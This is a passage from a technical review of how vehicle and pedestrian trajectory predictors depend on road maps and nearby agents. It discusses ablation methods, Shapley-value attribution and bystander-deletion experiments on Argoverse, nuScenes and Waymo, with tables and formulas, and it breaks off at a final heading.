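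Their evidence for the road-inference explanation comes from individual scenes, and unfamiliar input could also explain a forecast that runs off the road after a deletion. A better test would delete equal numbers of agents from two groups, one that outlines the road and one that reveals nothing about it, such as people standing in a square. If the predictor infers the road from agents, deleting the first group should have a larger effect. If unfamiliar input is the cause, the number of deleted agents should matter more than where they stood.

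This hypothesis is almost the opposite of what Liu and colleagues suggest about crowds. They think the map corrects misleading signals from agents, whereas under this hypothesis the predictor relies on agents for information that the map could provide better.

### Lanes really do constrain driving

Many researchers see nothing wrong with a model that depends on the map, because drivers mostly follow lanes. On this view, a predictor that gets worse without a map has lost real information, and the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that it relies on the map too much.

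Lanes also help a model interpret the movements of neighbouring agents. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction*, point out that two pairs of cars with similar recent positions may later do different things, such as merging, crossing or separating. Lane connections help to tell these cases apart. Their model nevertheless uses no map. To recover some of the missing cues, it predicts where each agent is heading.

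Road maps and nearby agents also provide overlapping information, since the tracks of other cars show where the road goes. Researchers who accept this tend to see the cost and age of stored maps as the main problem, but they propose different remedies.

One remedy is to use a coarser map. Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Navigation Maps for Learning-Based Motion Prediction*, argue that navigation maps hold up better on changing roads because they don't record lane positions, so they stay correct when a lane moves by a few metres. They also use HD maps during training, where these exist, to teach the model what to extract from the coarser map. *Map-Free Trajectory Prediction with Map Distillation and Hierarchical Encoding* (2024) also uses map information in training, but its model needs no map when it predicts.

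Another approach is to build the map while driving. Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Matters*, favour this but warn that sensor noise, blocked views and limited range all cause errors. If the mapping software wrongly detects a sharp turn and the predictor treats the map as certain, it will confidently forecast a turn that doesn't exist. They therefore pass the map's estimated uncertainty to the predictor. In the roadworks example, a model given the map's typical error there, 4 metres, would put only 20 percent of the weight on the map, and its forecast would be 0.7 metres off instead of 3.3.

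*BEVTraj* (2025) replaces the explicit map with a top-down view of features from live sensor data, which are meant to supply the road structure. *SIPTraj* (2026) accepts that such features can replace an HD map, but argues that earlier designs extract the same scene information regardless of which agent they are predicting, and don't model whether a path is physically feasible. According to the paper, HD maps had supplied this kind of structure implicitly.

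The most optimistic view is that a model can do without a road map. *MFTraj* (2024) argues that a graph network over road users compensates for the missing map, and that the model "adeptly discerns road semantics". The only evidence for the second claim is pictures of the model's predicted paths. Inferring the road from traffic in this way looks much like the behaviour that Roelofs and colleagues count as a fault. It is an unreliable shortcut for a model that has a correct map, but may be the best option for a model without one.

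A model that infers the road from traffic has nothing to work from at an empty junction. *BEVTraj* objects more broadly that such models capture the road only implicitly, which can fail where the layout tightly constrains movement. Although *GContextFormer* criticizes reliance on maps, it also reports a weakness in map-free models. Straight paths are so common in the training data that they can outweigh turns, and the forecasts then bend too little on curved ramps.

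### Where the views part

The disagreement starts with what removing an input proves. In a *retrained ablation*, researchers train a new model without the input and compare its performance with the full model's. The new model can learn to use other sources instead, so the performance gap measures what the input adds beyond them. In *test-time removal*, researchers delete the input from a model that was trained with it. The gap then reflects both how much that model depends on the input and the effect of giving it a kind of scene that was absent from its training.

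Suppose the full model has a minFDE of 1.0 metres, a model retrained without the map has 1.2, and the full model with its map deleted has 3.0. This would support Liu and colleagues, because other inputs could have replaced most of the map, but the full model never learned to use them that way. If the retrained model also had a minFDE of 3.0 metres, the map would hold information that the network couldn't get from its other inputs, and relying on it would be reasonable.

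Researchers also disagree about whether models respond to the neighbours that matter. The most informative scenes are those where one agent is known to influence another, such as a car braking for a pedestrian. If deleting the pedestrian hardly changes the forecast, Makansi and colleagues are right about that model. If deleting an irrelevant parked car changes it a lot, the result fits Roelofs and colleagues, particularly when the new forecast leaves the road. Large changes that differ between trained copies of the same model would favour Jost and colleagues' account. A model that responded to the pedestrian and ignored the parked car would be a counterexample to all three.

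Makansi and colleagues relied on the average change in error after deleting neighbours. Roelofs and colleagues introduced a score based on the average absolute change, because so many forecasts improved after a deletion. If deleting neighbours raises the error by 0.3 metres in half the scenes and lowers it by 0.3 metres in the other half, the first measure is zero and the second is 0.3 metres. The two studies' findings therefore conflict less than their conclusions do.

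The view that models trust the map too much and the view that they mostly extend past motion imply different behavior on unfamiliar roads. If a vehicle has been driving straight and the map shows a sharp bend just ahead, a model that relies on the map will predict a path around the bend, while one that relies on past motion will predict a path straight off the road. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* reduced such off-road predictions with additional training on bent roads, and *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reduced them with training penalties for leaving the road. Both results suggest that the networks can learn to use the road better than ordinary training teaches them to.

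However, a model should follow the map only when the map is right. A vehicle's straight history and a bend in the map aren't enough to determine whether the road bends or the map is wrong. That takes further evidence, such as live sensing or the tracks of cars ahead. A model could also fail in both cases, by following a wrong map whose lanes resemble those in its training data and ignoring a correct one whose lanes don't.

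The best way to test whether anything can replace the map is to compare versions of one network that use an HD map, a navigation map, a live map and no map. Comparing a new map-free model with older map-based ones confuses the effect of the map with the effects of other design differences. If the map-free version matched the HD version on sharp bends and at empty junctions as well as on average, that would support *MFTraj*. If the gap closed only when other cars were present, that would suggest that traffic is a partial substitute for the map. The case for live maps depends most on how they perform where the stored map is out of date, because a live map that only matches a correct HD map saves money but hasn't been shown to make the forecasts safer.

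## What happens to predictions when the map is removed or simplified

A predictor that loses its map may do slightly worse or fail badly, depending on whether it was trained without one. *Map-Free Trajectory Prediction with Map Distillation and Hierarchical Encoding* reports both outcomes for nearly identical networks on the Argoverse 1 test set, with a three-second horizon. The full network had the HD map in both training and testing. For the retrained ablation, the researchers removed the map-handling modules and trained the rest from scratch. For the test-time removal, they left the full network unchanged and withheld the map only during testing.

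| Version | minADE (k=6) | minFDE (k=6) | Miss rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the map | 0.80 m | 1.22 m | 13% | 1% |
| Trained and tested without the map | 0.86 m | 1.43 m | 18% | 6% |
| Tested without the map, trained to imitate the full network | 0.84 m | 1.38 m | 16% | 4% |
| Trained with the map, tested without it | 1.90 m | 3.77 m | 56% | 13% |

Training without the map raises the final error by 0.21 metres, or 17 percent. Removing the map from a network already trained with it raises the error by 2.55 metres, about twelve times as much. Only the 0.21 metres reflects map information that the tracks couldn't replace. The rest occurs because the network was never trained to forecast without lanes.

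The miss rates show the same pattern. The network trained with a map but tested without one missed in 56 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for the network trained without a map. So in at least 38 percent of cases, the map-trained network missed even though history and neighbours were enough for the other network to avoid a miss.

As with any test-time removal, part of the 3.77 metres may come from the unfamiliar input and not from reliance on the map. Without lanes, the layers that combine an agent with its lanes output vectors unlike any that the later layers received in training, which could spoil the forecast even for a car cruising down a straight road. A vehicle's software can also detect that it has no map for a road and switch to a network trained without one, in which case the increase in error is 0.21 metres again.

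The accuracy lost by retraining without the map also depends on the model's design. With the map, the larger version of HiVT is almost exactly as accurate as the full network above, with a minFDE of 1.23 metres against 1.22. When both are retrained without it, HiVT's minFDE rises by 0.31 metres to 1.54, and the other network's rises by 0.21 metres to 1.43. HiVT probably loses more because it was designed to use lanes, and removing them leaves a design that no one would have chosen for map-free prediction. Purpose-built map-free models, such as that of Xiong and colleagues, are based on this observation.

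The imitation row shows that the tracks contained some of the missing information. The map-free network in this row was trained by *distillation*, in which one network learns to reproduce the internal vectors of another. It received only tracks, but training penalised it when its vectors differed from those the full network computed for the same scene with the map. This closed about a quarter of the gap in minFDE (0.05 of 0.21 metres) and cut the off-road rate from 6 to 4 percent. Because the network still had no map at prediction time, the improvement came from extracting more information from the tracks than it did after ordinary training.

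### Replacing the HD map with a navigation map

Schmidt and colleagues tested how much of the HD map's benefit remains when a navigation map replaces it. They took the roads of Miami and Pittsburgh from OpenStreetMap, kept those open to cars, and converted their latitudes and longitudes into Argoverse's coordinates. They could do this because Argoverse 1 includes the origin of each city's coordinate system, which many other datasets do not.

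The resulting map represents each road only as a line through a series of points, with no lane count, speed limit or markings. Volunteers fill in such details unevenly, so Schmidt and colleagues left them all out to test how much the bare geometry helps. They placed a point every two metres along each road and fed the road segments to LaneGCN and HiVT in place of lane segments. They trained every version separately, so all the results are retrained ablations. The table gives minFDE for six paths on the validation set. "Gap closed" is the share of the difference between no map and the HD map that a version recovers.

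| Map at prediction time | LaneGCN | Gap closed | HiVT | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 m | 0% | 1.24 m | 0% |
| Navigation map | 1.21 m | 35% | 1.15 m | 43% |
| Navigation map, larger vectors | 1.21 m | 35% | 1.11 m | 62% |
| Navigation map, distillation | 1.20 m | 40% | 1.15 m | 43% |
| Navigation map, distillation, larger vectors | 1.17 m | 55% | 1.09 m | 71% |
| HD map | 1.08 m | 100% | 1.03 m | 100% |

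For LaneGCN with distillation and larger vectors, for example, the share is (1.28 − 1.17) / (1.28 − 1.08), or 55 percent. Because the errors are rounded to a centimetre and the whole gap is only about 20 centimetres, each share could be off by about five points.

Distillation here works much as it does for the map-free network, except that the imitating network has the navigation map. The "larger vectors" give each agent 50% more numbers, 192 instead of 128 for LaneGCN and 96 instead of 64 for HiVT. The imitation penalty doesn't apply to the extra numbers, so the network can use them for information that is in the navigation map but not in the HD map.

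For HiVT, most of the improvement beyond the plain navigation map comes from the larger vectors. Distillation gained nothing at the original size and 2 centimetres at the larger size. The headline figure of 71 percent compares HiVT with larger vectors against no-map and HD-map versions with smaller ones, and a larger HiVT might have done better with either of those too. At equal size, the navigation map closes 43 percent of the gap. For LaneGCN, the larger vectors alone made no difference, and distillation produced the whole increase from 35 to 55 percent.

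A line down the middle of the road gives a third to a half of the benefit of a centimetre-accurate lane map, at least in these two cities. That is a large share, given how poorly the line locates a car. On a road with four lanes of 3.5 metres each, a car in the outermost lane drives more than 5 metres from the centre, so the network can't be using the line as a path to follow. More likely, it learns from the line that the road bends left in 30 metres, or that a side street opens on the right, and combines this with the car's current position and heading.

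Schmidt and colleagues also found that, among cases where even the best predicted path ended more than 2 metres from the truth, using the navigation map consistently led to fewer high errors than using no map. This suggests that the navigation map mainly keeps the model from missing a manoeuvre altogether. In one pictured example, both map-based versions of LaneGCN predicted a turn that the map-free version missed. In another, the car turned into a road that meets its own at an acute angle, and neither the map-free version nor the navigation-map version predicted the turn. Schmidt and colleagues reviewed over 400 scenes and found only two clear failures of this kind.

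The method is intended for training where HD maps exist and driving where they don't. The experiment doesn't quite test that, because the training and validation scenes both come from Miami and Pittsburgh. OpenStreetMap may also be less complete elsewhere.

### Thinning out the HD map

Gómez-Huélamo and colleagues kept the HD map but gave their network at most three lane centrelines from it, all ones that the target agent could plausibly follow. Their software estimates the agent's speed $v$ and acceleration $a$ from its history, computes how far it should travel in the time $t$ as $vt + \frac{1}{2}at^2$, and cuts the centrelines off at about that distance.

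A small network retrained without any map had a minFDE of 1.56 metres for six paths on the Argoverse 1 validation set. Adding the single most plausible centreline reduced the error to 1.42 metres, and using three centrelines reduced it to 1.39. Random points scattered around the centrelines to represent the drivable area brought no further gain, so most of the improvement came from one centreline. With improved training for both versions, the errors were 1.43 metres without the map and 1.28 with it. A full lane graph may help more, since LaneGCN reaches 1.08 metres with one, but LaneGCN also has about eight times as many parameters.

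On the test set, the same two versions had errors of 2.67 metres without the map and 1.63 metres with it, so the benefit of the map grew from 0.15 metres on the validation set to 1.04. This is the largest effect of any retrained ablation on Argoverse 1, but it probably reflects a fault in that one map-free model. Argoverse's test scenes are harder for all models, and LaneGCN's error rises from validation to test by 26 percent with the map and 33 percent without it. The error of Gómez-Huélamo and colleagues' model rises by a similar 27 percent with the map, but by 87 percent without it.

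One possible cause is the choice of neighbours, which was limited to agents visible for all five seconds of a scene. Three of those seconds are the future, which the test set withholds, so the same filter can't be applied there. A change in the set of neighbours would hurt the map-free version most, because it has no map to rely on instead.

Giving a network more map data does not always improve its predictions. *Recall to Predict* (2026) reports a minFDE for six paths of 1.349 metres for a version of its network that receives 128 map polylines, 1.244 with 256 and 1.299 with 512. The paper attributes the worse result at 512 to distant, irrelevant lanes taking attention away from the lanes that matter. This is plausible, since many tiny softmax weights can add up, but two training runs of the same network might also differ by 5 centimetres.

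A coarser map can also have no effect on a model's accuracy because the model's architecture doesn't use the missing features. Yao trained several models to predict six seconds ahead, on the original Argoverse 2 data and on a version with reduced map information. The accuracy of one of them, FMAE, did not change for this reason. That result is not evidence that the features are useless, or that FMAE is robust to losing a map.

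### Does AgentFormer rely dangerously on the map?

The evidence for Liu and colleagues' warning about over-reliance comes from one model and one dataset. The model, a transformer introduced in *AgentFormer* (2021), crops an image of the map around each agent, runs it through a small image network, and attaches the result to the agent's track. Liu and colleagues report that on 9,041 nuScenes samples, average error rose from 1.86 metres with the map to 1.98 without it (6 percent), and final error rose from 3.89 to 4.21 metres (8 percent).

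To express how much the map matters, they define a score called Map Information Effectiveness:

$$\text{MIE} = \frac{E_{o} - E_{w}}{\sqrt{E_{o}}}$$

Here $E_o$ is the error without the map and $E_w$ the error with it. A higher score means that the model depends more on the map. The square root is there to offset differences in scale between groups of scenes, but it removes only part of them. If the map cuts one group's error from 4.0 to 3.6 metres and another's from 9.0 to 8.1, it has removed a tenth of the error in both, yet the scores are 0.2 and 0.3. Groups that are hard to predict therefore look more dependent on the map than they are. (The scores published for each group also match the formula only if one divides by the root of the error *with* the map.)

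Here are the final errors by group, with the percentage increase beside the score:

| Scenes | With map | Without map | Increase | Published MIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.89 m | 4.21 m | 8.1% | 0.162 |
| 1 agent | 4.67 m | 5.16 m | 10.3% | 0.224 |
| 2–3 agents | 4.30 m | 4.72 m | 9.8% | 0.204 |
| 4–8 agents | 3.88 m | 4.15 m | 7.0% | 0.139 |
| 9 or more agents | 3.71 m | 4.17 m | 12.4% | 0.240 |
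| Straight road | 3.81 m | 4.15 m | 9.1% | 0.177 |
| Curved road | 4.97 m | 5.41 m | 8.8% | 0.196 |

In percentage terms, the difference between curved and straight roads is negligible. The average error rises by 7.2 percent on curves and 6.9 percent on straight roads, while the final error rises slightly less on curves. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that curved roads make the model significantly more dependent on the map, because the score is higher there.

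The paper's text overstates the effect on curves because it compares the wrong cells of the table. It gives the average error on curved roads as rising from 1.95 to 2.42 metres without the map, but 1.95 metres is the error on straight roads without the map. For curved roads, the table gives 2.26 metres with the map and 2.43 without it. The text has the same problem with the final error, which it gives as rising from 4.15 to 5.41 metres, while the table gives 4.97 to 5.41. The increases in the table are 7 and 9 percent, but the figures in the text imply 24 and 30 percent.

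The results by road shape don't match the overall result well, either. Removing the map raises the final error by 0.35 metres on straight roads and 0.44 metres on curved ones, so the average over both groups should fall between those figures, but the overall increase is only 0.32 metres. Either some scenes belong to neither group or the figures come from different runs.

What the 8 percent can mean depends on whether Liu and colleagues removed the map at test time or used a model built without it, and it was almost certainly the latter. Their description is unclear. They say that they kept or removed the semantic information and never mention retraining, which suggests test-time removal. But the original *AgentFormer* paper reports an average error of 1.97 metres and a final error of 4.21 for a variant without the map, against 1.86 and 3.89 for the full model. Liu and colleagues report the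 same figures, except that one differs by a centimetre. Test-time removal would be very unlikely to produce such a close match by chance, especially since it tripled the final error in the one clear case on Argoverse.

The match also shows that the setup differs from the one Liu and colleagues describe. They state a three-second horizon with 20 sampled paths, but the original figures are for six seconds and five paths. With ten paths, the original paper reports a final error of 2.86 metres with the map and 3.14 metres without it, an increase of 10 percent.

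If AgentFormer was retrained for the map ablation, the result shows that a network trained without the map does nearly as well as one trained with it, which is not evidence of over-reliance. Most of the map's information was either available from other inputs or never extracted. The second explanation is plausible because a small image network reading a cropped picture may get much less out of a map than LaneGCN gets from the lane graph. LaneGCN loses 19 percent of its accuracy without the map, even on a horizon half as long. AgentFormer might therefore be closer to under-using its map.

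However, an average increase of 0.32 metres could hide a few very large errors, so it doesn't prove that the model is safe without a map. Liu and colleagues show two intersection scenes with few other agents in which the predicted paths lead to collisions even when the model has the map, and to more collisions when it doesn't. They chose those scenes for their large errors, so the pictures don't show how common such failures are. A count of large errors, like that of Schmidt and colleagues, would be more useful here.

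### What the map and nearby agents both provide

Removing one source at a time can understate how much a model gets from both. Take an invented model with an error of 2.0 metres when it has neither the map nor the neighbours, 1.5 with only the map, 1.7 with only the neighbours, and 1.4 with both. Starting from nothing, the map saves 0.5 metres and the neighbours save 0.3. If they held entirely separate information, one might expect the two together to save 0.8. They save 0.6. The other 0.2 metres is something that either source can supply and that the model needs only once:

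$$\text{overlap} = E_{\text{neither}} - E_{\text{map}} - E_{\text{neighbours}} + E_{\text{both}} = 2.0 - 1.5 - 1.7 + 1.4 = 0.2$$

Removing the neighbours from the full model raises the error by only 0.1 metres, while removing the map raises it by 0.3. Neither experiment reveals the 0.2 metres of improvement that either source can provide, because the remaining source still provides it. The small increase from removing the neighbours therefore doesn't show that they hardly matter.

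Zaech, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Action Sequence Predictions of Vehicles in Urban Environments*, found on Argoverse 1 that neighbours improve predictions much less when the network also has the map. Their network predicts actions instead of positions. For every tenth of a second over the next three seconds, it gives the probability that a car is cruising, turning left, turning right, or changing lanes to the left or right. They trained a version for each combination of inputs and scored it by mean average precision over the five actions, where higher is better. The score was 0.375 with the target agent alone, 0.490 with neighbours added, 0.602 with the map added, and 0.614 with both. Neighbours therefore added 0.115 without the map and 0.012 with it. Zaech and colleagues attribute this to redundant information in the two sources.

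Their experiment favours the map in one respect. Software labelled the 228,000 training and validation sequences by matching each recorded track to a chain of lane segments in the HD map and reading the actions off the map, so a car counted as turning left when its lane segment was marked as a left turn. A network given the lane centrelines therefore has input from the same map that produced its labels. The team also had 2,245 hand-labelled sequences, but ran the input ablation on the automatically labelled validation set. That may inflate the map's score, though it doesn't explain why neighbours helped so much when the map was absent.

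The Waymo data are a cleaner test because the scores measure distance from recorded positions. Ettinger and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on one second of history and added the map, the neighbours or both. The table gives minADE over eight seconds in metres. The last column covers vehicles in scenes that Waymo selected for interaction, where the two interacting agents are scored jointly.

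| Inputs besides history | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Vehicles, interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.63 | 0.73 | 1.86 | 4.16 |
| Neighbours | 1.67 | 0.74 | 1.50 | 2.89 |
| Map | 1.54 | 0.66 | 1.36 | 2.94 |
| Both | 1.36 | 0.63 | 1.29 | 2.45 |
| Overlap | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.29 | 0.78 |

For vehicles in the standard set, the information that the map and the neighbours share improves predictions more than the information unique to either one. Removing the map increases the prediction error by 1.09 metres if the model has no information about neighbours, and by 0.31 metres if it does. For pedestrians, the map and the neighbours share almost no information, because pedestrians don't follow lanes and so the people around them don't reveal lanes that the map also shows.

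In the interactive scenes, the map and the neighbours reduce prediction error by about the same amount. The overlap between them accounts for 46 percent of their combined reduction, instead of 61 percent. This is what one would expect if neighbours in those scenes also provide information about who goes first that the map lacks.

The map and nearby agents can remove much of the same prediction error without containing the same information. Some of a driver's future can't be predicted from any input, so every version of the model has some minimum error. Once the map has brought the error near that minimum, adding nearby agents can reduce it only slightly, even if they provide entirely different information. The sharp contrast between vehicles and pedestrians suggests that shared information about the road partly explains the overlap, but pedestrians also had much less error to remove.

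Traffic signals may be another example. Giving the Waymo model the state of the lights lowered the vehicle error only from 1.36 to 1.34 metres. A queue of stopped cars already shows that the light is red. Best-of-six scoring also hides part of the benefit, as it does for oncoming cars at a left turn.

The density figures of Liu and colleagues partly fit the idea that neighbours and the map provide overlapping information. The map reduces the final error by 0.48 metres in scenes with one agent but by only 0.27 metres in scenes with four to eight, as expected if neighbours increasingly provide the same information. With nine or more agents, the reduction rises again to 0.46 metres. Liu and colleagues suspect that crowds give misleading signals, which should make forecasts without the map worse, but the error of those forecasts is only 2 centimetres higher than in scenes with four to eight agents.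 Another possible explanation is that crowded scenes are more often large junctions, where the road offers more routes and a map has more to add.

### Longer horizons and shorter histories

The map should matter more the further ahead a model predicts, and one ablation shows this within a single model. *Frozen LLMs as Map-Aware Spatio-Temporal Reasoners for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses a large language model with fixed weights as part of the predictor, and adds the neighbours first and then the HD map. For two-second predictions, the map brought no significant improvement, and with LLaMA2 as the language model it raised the average error by 4.91 percent. At longer horizons it lowered both the average and the final error. Because the map was added after the neighbours, these figures measure only its additional contribution, and any benefit that either input could provide is credited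 to the neighbours.

Comparisons between datasets don't show the same consistent trend. Removing the map raises minADE by about 10 percent for LaneGCN and HiVT over three seconds on Argoverse 1, 6 percent for AgentFormer over six seconds on nuScenes, and 23 percent for the Waymo vehicle model over eight seconds. In the AgentFormer and Waymo tests, neighbours were still available. The nuScenes result breaks the pattern, and the strength of the map encoder is at least as good an explanation for it as the horizon.

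The Waymo models also get less history, about one second compared with two on Argoverse 1 and nuScenes. A shorter history gives a model less evidence of whether a car is slowing for a turn, so the model may need the map more. The tasks also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the inputs. Yao compared the paths of Waymo agents over 4.1 seconds, starting either 1.1 or 5 seconds into the recording, and found that the paths with the earlier start deviated more from constant velocity. A Waymo model that starts predicting after one second therefore has to predict more turns and speed changes than it would later in the same recordings, and a map helps most in these cases. Part of the 23 percent may come from the early start rather than the longer horizon.

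## What happens to predictions when nearby agents are removed

The map can be removed from a scene in a single deletion, but removing neighbours requires choosing which ones, because one scene may contain three and the next sixty. Neighbours can also mask each other's effect. If two pedestrians cross the road together, deleting either one alone still leaves the approaching car a reason to stop, so neither seems to matter.

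Makansi and colleagues measured the influence of neighbours with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit for a prediction among all the inputs, and found models that ignore neighbours. Roelofs and colleagues asked people which neighbours mattered, then deleted agents in groups, and found models that react to neighbours that people had judged irrelevant.

### Dividing the credit

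Shapley values come from a problem about teams. Several players win a prize together, and each should get a share that reflects what they added. Here the players are the model's inputs, namely the target agent's history and each of its neighbours, and the prize is the accuracy of the forecast. If $v(S)$ is the model's accuracy when it has only the inputs in the set $S$, the share of input $i$ is

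$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=k,\; i \notin S}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. The bracket is the improvement from adding input $i$ to the set $S$. The inner sum and its factor average these improvements over all sets of the same size $k$, and the outer sum averages the results over the sizes.

Take a car approaching two pedestrians who are crossing together, and suppose the model's error depends on its inputs as follows.

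| Inputs present | Error |
|---|---|
| None, or pedestrians only | 10 m |
| History only | 4 m |
| History and one pedestrian | 1 m |
| History and both pedestrians | 1 m |

Adding the first pedestrian helps in only one of the four possible situations, when the model has the history but not the second pedestrian. The improvement there is 3 metres and its weight is 1/6, so the first pedestrian's share is 0.5 metres. The second pedestrian also gets 0.5 metres, and the history gets 8. The shares add up to 9 metres, the whole improvement from 10 metres to 1. Deleting one pedestrian at a time would have given each a share of zero.

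A neighbour's Shapley value can be much smaller than the increase in error from removing that neighbour. In the example, deleting both pedestrians raises the error by 3 metres, but their Shapley values add up to only 1 metre, because the formula also averages over cases where the model lacks the history, and the pedestrians don't help in those cases.

To compute $v(S)$, one has to decide what it means for a model to lack an input. Replacing a neighbour's track with zeros or with a random track still gives the model something to react to. The models that Makansi and colleagues tested pass information along the edges of a graph, so they cut the edge instead. In the simplest case the target agent $i$ receives the average of the edge vectors from $N(i)$, the neighbours connected to it:

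$$\bar{E}_i = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} E_{ij}$$

Here $E_{ij}$ encodes the relation between the target agent and neighbour $j$. Removing $j$ from $N(i)$ has the same effect as if that neighbour had never been in the scene. This is less disruptive than withholding the map from a network trained with one, because training data usually include some scenes with few neighbours. The target agent's own history is not an edge that can be removed, so the team replaced it with a stationary track.

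Neighbours differ from scene to scene, so it makes no sense to average the value of "neighbour 3" over a dataset. The team instead took the highest value among the neighbours in each scene and averaged that over scenes:

$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{j} \phi_j\right]$$

Makansi and colleagues call the largest of the neighbours' values the *social interaction score*. Taking the maximum favours the models, because the largest of ten values would usually be positive even if they were all noise around zero. As a control, they also added an agent from another moment or another scene and computed its value. This value should be about zero, although they note that a random pedestrian placed right in front of someone might reasonably change the forecast.

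### Pedestrians, cars and basketball players

The study covered three published models. Trajectron++ sums the neighbours of each type before encoding them. PECNet predicts a person's destination and then the path to it. Social-STGCNN applies graph convolutions to pedestrians. The team also built Trajectron++Edge, a variant with a deeper history encoder and a separate edge for every neighbour.

On ETH-UCY, Stanford Drone and nuScenes, predictions were attributed almost entirely to the history. The social interaction score was close to zero and almost identical to the random agent's. The scores appear only as bar charts, but the team also reported each model's error before and after cutting all edges to neighbours at test time. The table gives minADE with neighbours, then without.

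| Model | ETH-UCY | Stanford Drone | nuScenes | SportVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 → 0.31 | 1.35 → 1.35 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 4.86 → 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 → 0.30 | 1.39 → 1.39 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 4.78 → 7.49 |
| PECNet | – | 9.29 → 9.28 | – | 7.95 → 9.78 |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 → 0.45 | – | – | – |

The errors in the first three columns are in metres, except PECNet's on Stanford Drone, which are in pixels. The SportVU data record professional basketball, with ten players and the ball in every scene. On these data, removing the neighbours raised minADE by 36 percent for Trajectron++ and by 57 percent for Trajectron++Edge, whose final error more than doubled. Real neighbours also received much more credit than random ones.

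PECNet's final error on SportVU was 17.38 both with and without neighbours, because the model predicts the endpoint from the player's history alone and uses neighbours only to predict the path to it. The unchanged error is therefore not evidence about whether the end of a player's run depends on the other players.

On nuScenes, Trajectron++Edge roughly halved the error of Trajectron++, from 0.49 to 0.26 metres, and kept the whole gain when nearby agents were removed. The improvement must have come from something other than information about those agents, most likely the deeper history encoder.

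Removing neighbours at test time can't show whether they would have been useful to a model that had learned to use them. Makansi and colleagues therefore trained Trajectron++ from scratch on ETH-UCY without neighbours. Its error was the same as the normal model's, which agrees with the test-time result, at least on this dataset. They also tried replacing dropped basketball players with random ones from other games instead of deleting them, and the conclusions didn't change.

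An average difference of one centimetre can still matter. If including a neighbour improved the forecast by half a metre in one scene out of fifty and had no effect in the others, the average benefit would be 1 centimetre. Two of the basketball scenes show how uneven the benefit can be. In one, the player's own past motion gets nearly all of the credit. In the other, which is a counter-attack, three other players and the ball get most of it, and one player running the opposite way makes the forecast worse.

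The map receives no score. The formal task description includes only the agents' past tracks as input, and the nuScenes map is mentioned only as a feature of the dataset, so the ranking of history above neighbours doesn't show where the map would rank. Leaving out the map also affects what a neighbour's score means. When two cars brake for the same red light, each one's braking helps predict the other's, even though neither influences the other. Makansi and colleagues allow a causal reading of a positive score only if there is no such hidden common cause, an assumption that traffic lights and lanes constantly violate. This makes the near-zero scores on nuScenes more striking, because even neighbours that only reveal the state of the light should have raised the scores.

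### Deleting agents that people judged irrelevant

Roelofs and colleagues used the Waymo validation data and newer, larger models. Five people watched each 20-second recording in a 3D viewer and marked every agent that might influence how a human would drive the autonomous vehicle. The team told them to include an agent if in doubt, and counted an agent as influential if at least one of the five marked it. Twenty-four percent of the influential agents were marked by only one person. The rule makes it unlikely that the remaining agents, the bystanders, include a truly influential one.

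On average, 13 percent of the agents in a scene were influential. Their mean distance from the vehicle was 28 metres, compared with 49 metres for all agents. Cyclists were the most likely to be influential, followed by cars and then pedestrians. The team suggests this is because cyclists share the road but do not keep to its boundaries as cars do, while many cars are parked and many pedestrians stay on the pavement.

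The labels describe influence on the autonomous vehicle only, so the experiment evaluates forecasts of that vehicle's path. The team deleted agents in four ways, by marking the whole track of each deleted agent as missing:

1. all influential agents;
2. all bystanders;
3. a random selection of bystanders, equal in number to the influential agents;
4. all stationary agents, meaning those that move less than 10 centimetres.

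MultiPath++, a recurrent network with 125 million parameters, had an average minADE of 0.376 metres for six paths before any deletion.

| Deleted agents | Average minADE afterwards | Average absolute change per scene | Scenes where the error fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 0.425 m | 0.153 m | 42.7% |
| All bystanders | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 43.0% |
| Equal number of bystanders | 0.378 m | 0.062 m | 49.6% |
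| Stationary | 0.387 m | 0.094 m | 51.0% |

Deleting every bystander raised the average error by only 1.9 centimetres, about 5 percent, because decreases in some scenes offset most of the increases in others. The average change per scene, in either direction, was 14.1 centimetres, or 37.5 percent of the original error. Averaged over all scenes, the increases came to 8.0 centimetres and the decreases to 6.1. Most scenes barely changed, but a small share changed by more than a metre, and a few by up to 8 metres.

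A change in minADE might only mean that the best of six reasonable paths is now slightly further from the one the driver took. So the team also drew the six paths from before and after each deletion on a grid of half-metre cells and measured how much the two sets overlapped. This comparison doesn't use the driver's actual path, and again, deleting all bystanders moved the predicted paths much more than deleting a few.

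Surprisingly, deleting the agents that people had judged important reduced the error in 43 percent of scenes. The labels may be part of the reason. People judged 20 seconds of driving, but Waymo cuts each recording into overlapping 9-second examples, so a cyclist who matters only at second 18 still counts as influential in an example that ends at second 9. The generous voting rule also labels some agents as influential that had little effect. Both would reduce the harm from deleting the influential group.

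The models do better in the comparison of equal numbers than in the rest of the table. When the team deleted as many bystanders as there were influential agents, the average change was 6.2 centimetres, compared with 15.3 for the influential agents. The average error rose by 0.2 centimetres, compared with 4.9. MultiPath++ is therefore more sensitive to the removal of influential agents, as it should be. But those agents were also much nearer, so it is hard to tell whether the model distinguishes relevant agents or simply gives more weight to close ones.

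The other models showed the same pattern to different degrees. Across six versions of three architectures, deleting the bystanders changed the error by an average of 25 to 38 percent. The most accurate model did not have the smallest percentage change. Wayformer, a transformer, was less sensitive to the deletion of distant agents, but Scene Transformer remained sensitive to it. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that Scene Transformer's single coordinate system for the whole scene makes it sensitive to large coordinate values.

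### Reading the road from bystanders

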